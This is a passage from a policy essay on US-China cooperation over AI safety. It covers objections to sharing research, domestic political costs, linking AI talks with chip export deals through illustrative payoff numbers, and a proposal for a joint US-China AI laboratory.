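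The numbers are invented, and real officials would struggle to estimate either side of the calculation. But it shows why banning all sharing of safety research is as hard to defend as sharing all of it.

### Does cooperation reward the rival?

Drexel also objects that American talk of catastrophe helps China win over other countries. Some developing countries suspect that safety rules are meant to hold them back. Drexel considers China's weak safety culture the greatest source of catastrophic risk, so spreading American AI around the world might do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing would.

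That could be true without being a reason to refuse talks. Choosing an American model does not make a bank in Jakarta any safer from an agent that escapes in Shenzhen. Drexel's recommendations are also milder than the argument suggests. They include more diplomacy on AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, on AI safety. Drexel rates the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks as "medium-low", the highest rating of the four areas.

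Talks can also raise a rival's standing. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters story, reports analysts' view that Trump gained little from the year's three summits while Xi strengthened his position in the world. This is a better argument against summits than against meetings of engineers, which get little publicity. But the two are hard to separate, because a technical group has little authority unless leaders support it, and Beijing's delegation might be political anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China could send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's seven-person top leadership body.

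Politicians at home may punish contact even when it is in the country's interest. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) adds that political changes in Washington could test the improvement in relations. A member of Congress who defends an exchange with Chinese scientists may be blamed if a secret leaks, but gets no credit if the exchange prevents an accident.

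Chinese participants get discouraged too. Kulacki quotes one veteran of the unofficial nuclear talks who had "lost heart" after nearly twenty years and blamed the United States. Yet China sent 17 people, plus a group of young scientists, to the 2024 round in Shanghai, and insisted on a session for the younger generation despite initial American objections. Kulacki sees this as an investment in later negotiations.

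The usual reply to the political objection is to separate the areas, because a politician can then be tough on chips and still support a warning line. Brundage and Werner add that Trump's preference for deals based on interests might make a narrow agreement easier than it was under a president who also wanted to defend a liberal world order. The events of 2026 partly support them. When politics rules out direct talks, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests that Washington work with Britain and Japan on international rules instead. That would allow some progress, but neither ally could tell Washington what an AI agent from Shenzhen was doing.

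### Trading across areas

The main alternative to separation is issue linkage. MacCarthy and Schonander give an example of the kind of deal they oppose. The United States would let China buy more powerful chips, and China would restrict its open-weight models. Suppose the two governments value the concessions like this:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **China withholds open-weight models that fail a safety test** | +5 | −2 |
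| **The United States sells China more powerful chips** | −2 | +4 |
| **Both together** | +3 | +2 |

In separate talks, China would refuse the safety test and the United States would refuse to sell the chips, because each would lose by its own concession. A single negotiation over both could leave the United States 3 units better off and China 2. Linking the two issues can therefore produce agreements that separate talks cannot. However, China could drop the safety test a year later, and the United States could not take the chips back. Selling the chips in instalments could reduce that risk.

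Washington and Beijing already make deals like this. They agreed to a one-year truce over export controls in Busan in October 2025. According to ChinaFile, Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends trade restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that chip-makers and other manufacturers need. Neither government was likely to give up its restrictions for nothing. But both kept the power to restore them, so each can threaten to do so in the next dispute.

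The main weakness of linkage is that a quarrel over one issue can end cooperation on another. Suppose the two countries have a 20 percent chance each year of a serious quarrel over AI safety, and the same chance over chips and over Taiwan, each independent of the others. If only a quarrel over AI safety would close the AI incident channel, the channel has an 80 percent chance of surviving the year. If a quarrel over any of the three would close it, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. After three years, the separate channel has a 51 percent chance of still being open and the linked one about 13 percent.

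Whether to link issues therefore depends on what the two sides could agree on without linking them. Restrictions on open-weight models would significantly disadvantage China, so Beijing might accept them only in exchange for something else, and a fragile linked deal would be better than none. Both governments want the incident channel for its own sake, so tying it to chips would gain nothing and could close it when it is most needed.

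So far, the two governments have linked AI talks to trade more than MacCarthy and Schonander would like. The trade negotiators run the AI talks, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that September's exchange on AI took place during consultations on the economy and trade. No published term of the incident channel makes it depend on tariffs. But if the trade truce expires in January without a replacement, the officials responsible for AI safety will also be fighting over tariffs.

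### A single laboratory for both countries

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, reject the tiers for the opposite reason from most critics. They conclude that the two countries should build the most powerful models together, whereas Drexel argues that the United States should extend its lead because the tiers share the same technology.

One proposal for sharing AI models starts from the danger that losing an AI race could leave the slower country at the winner's mercy and tempt it to attack before the race is over. Disarmament worked for nuclear weapons partly because a country that built fewer missiles could spend the money on schools and hospitals. But a country that gave up frontier AI would lose new medicines and economic growth along with the military uses. Because software is free to copy, the leader could instead end the race by sharing its best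 model, though it might share an inferior one and keep the best for itself.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory and suggest calling it OpenSeek, after OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would combine a leading laboratory from each country, and both governments would channel their AI investment into it so that it stayed ahead of every competitor. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power for running the models, because a country that could run far fewer copies would still be at a disadvantage.

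The plan gives more weight to relative gains than most proposals for cooperation do. If both countries receive the same model at the same time, neither falls behind, and neither has to cut corners on safety to keep up. Researchers at a joint laboratory could also study how to control its models without worrying that their findings might help the other side.

A joint laboratory doesn't fully solve the problem of secret models. Each government would be safe only if it knew the other had no better model hidden away, and leading American companies already hold stronger models than they release. The two countries would need much the same inspections as for an agreement to slow down. If both relied on one base model, a hidden flaw could also affect both countries' hospitals, banks and armed forces on the same day. To equalise computing power, Washington would have to help China obtain the chips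 it now restricts, which makes the joint laboratory the proposal most dependent on settling the rivalry first.
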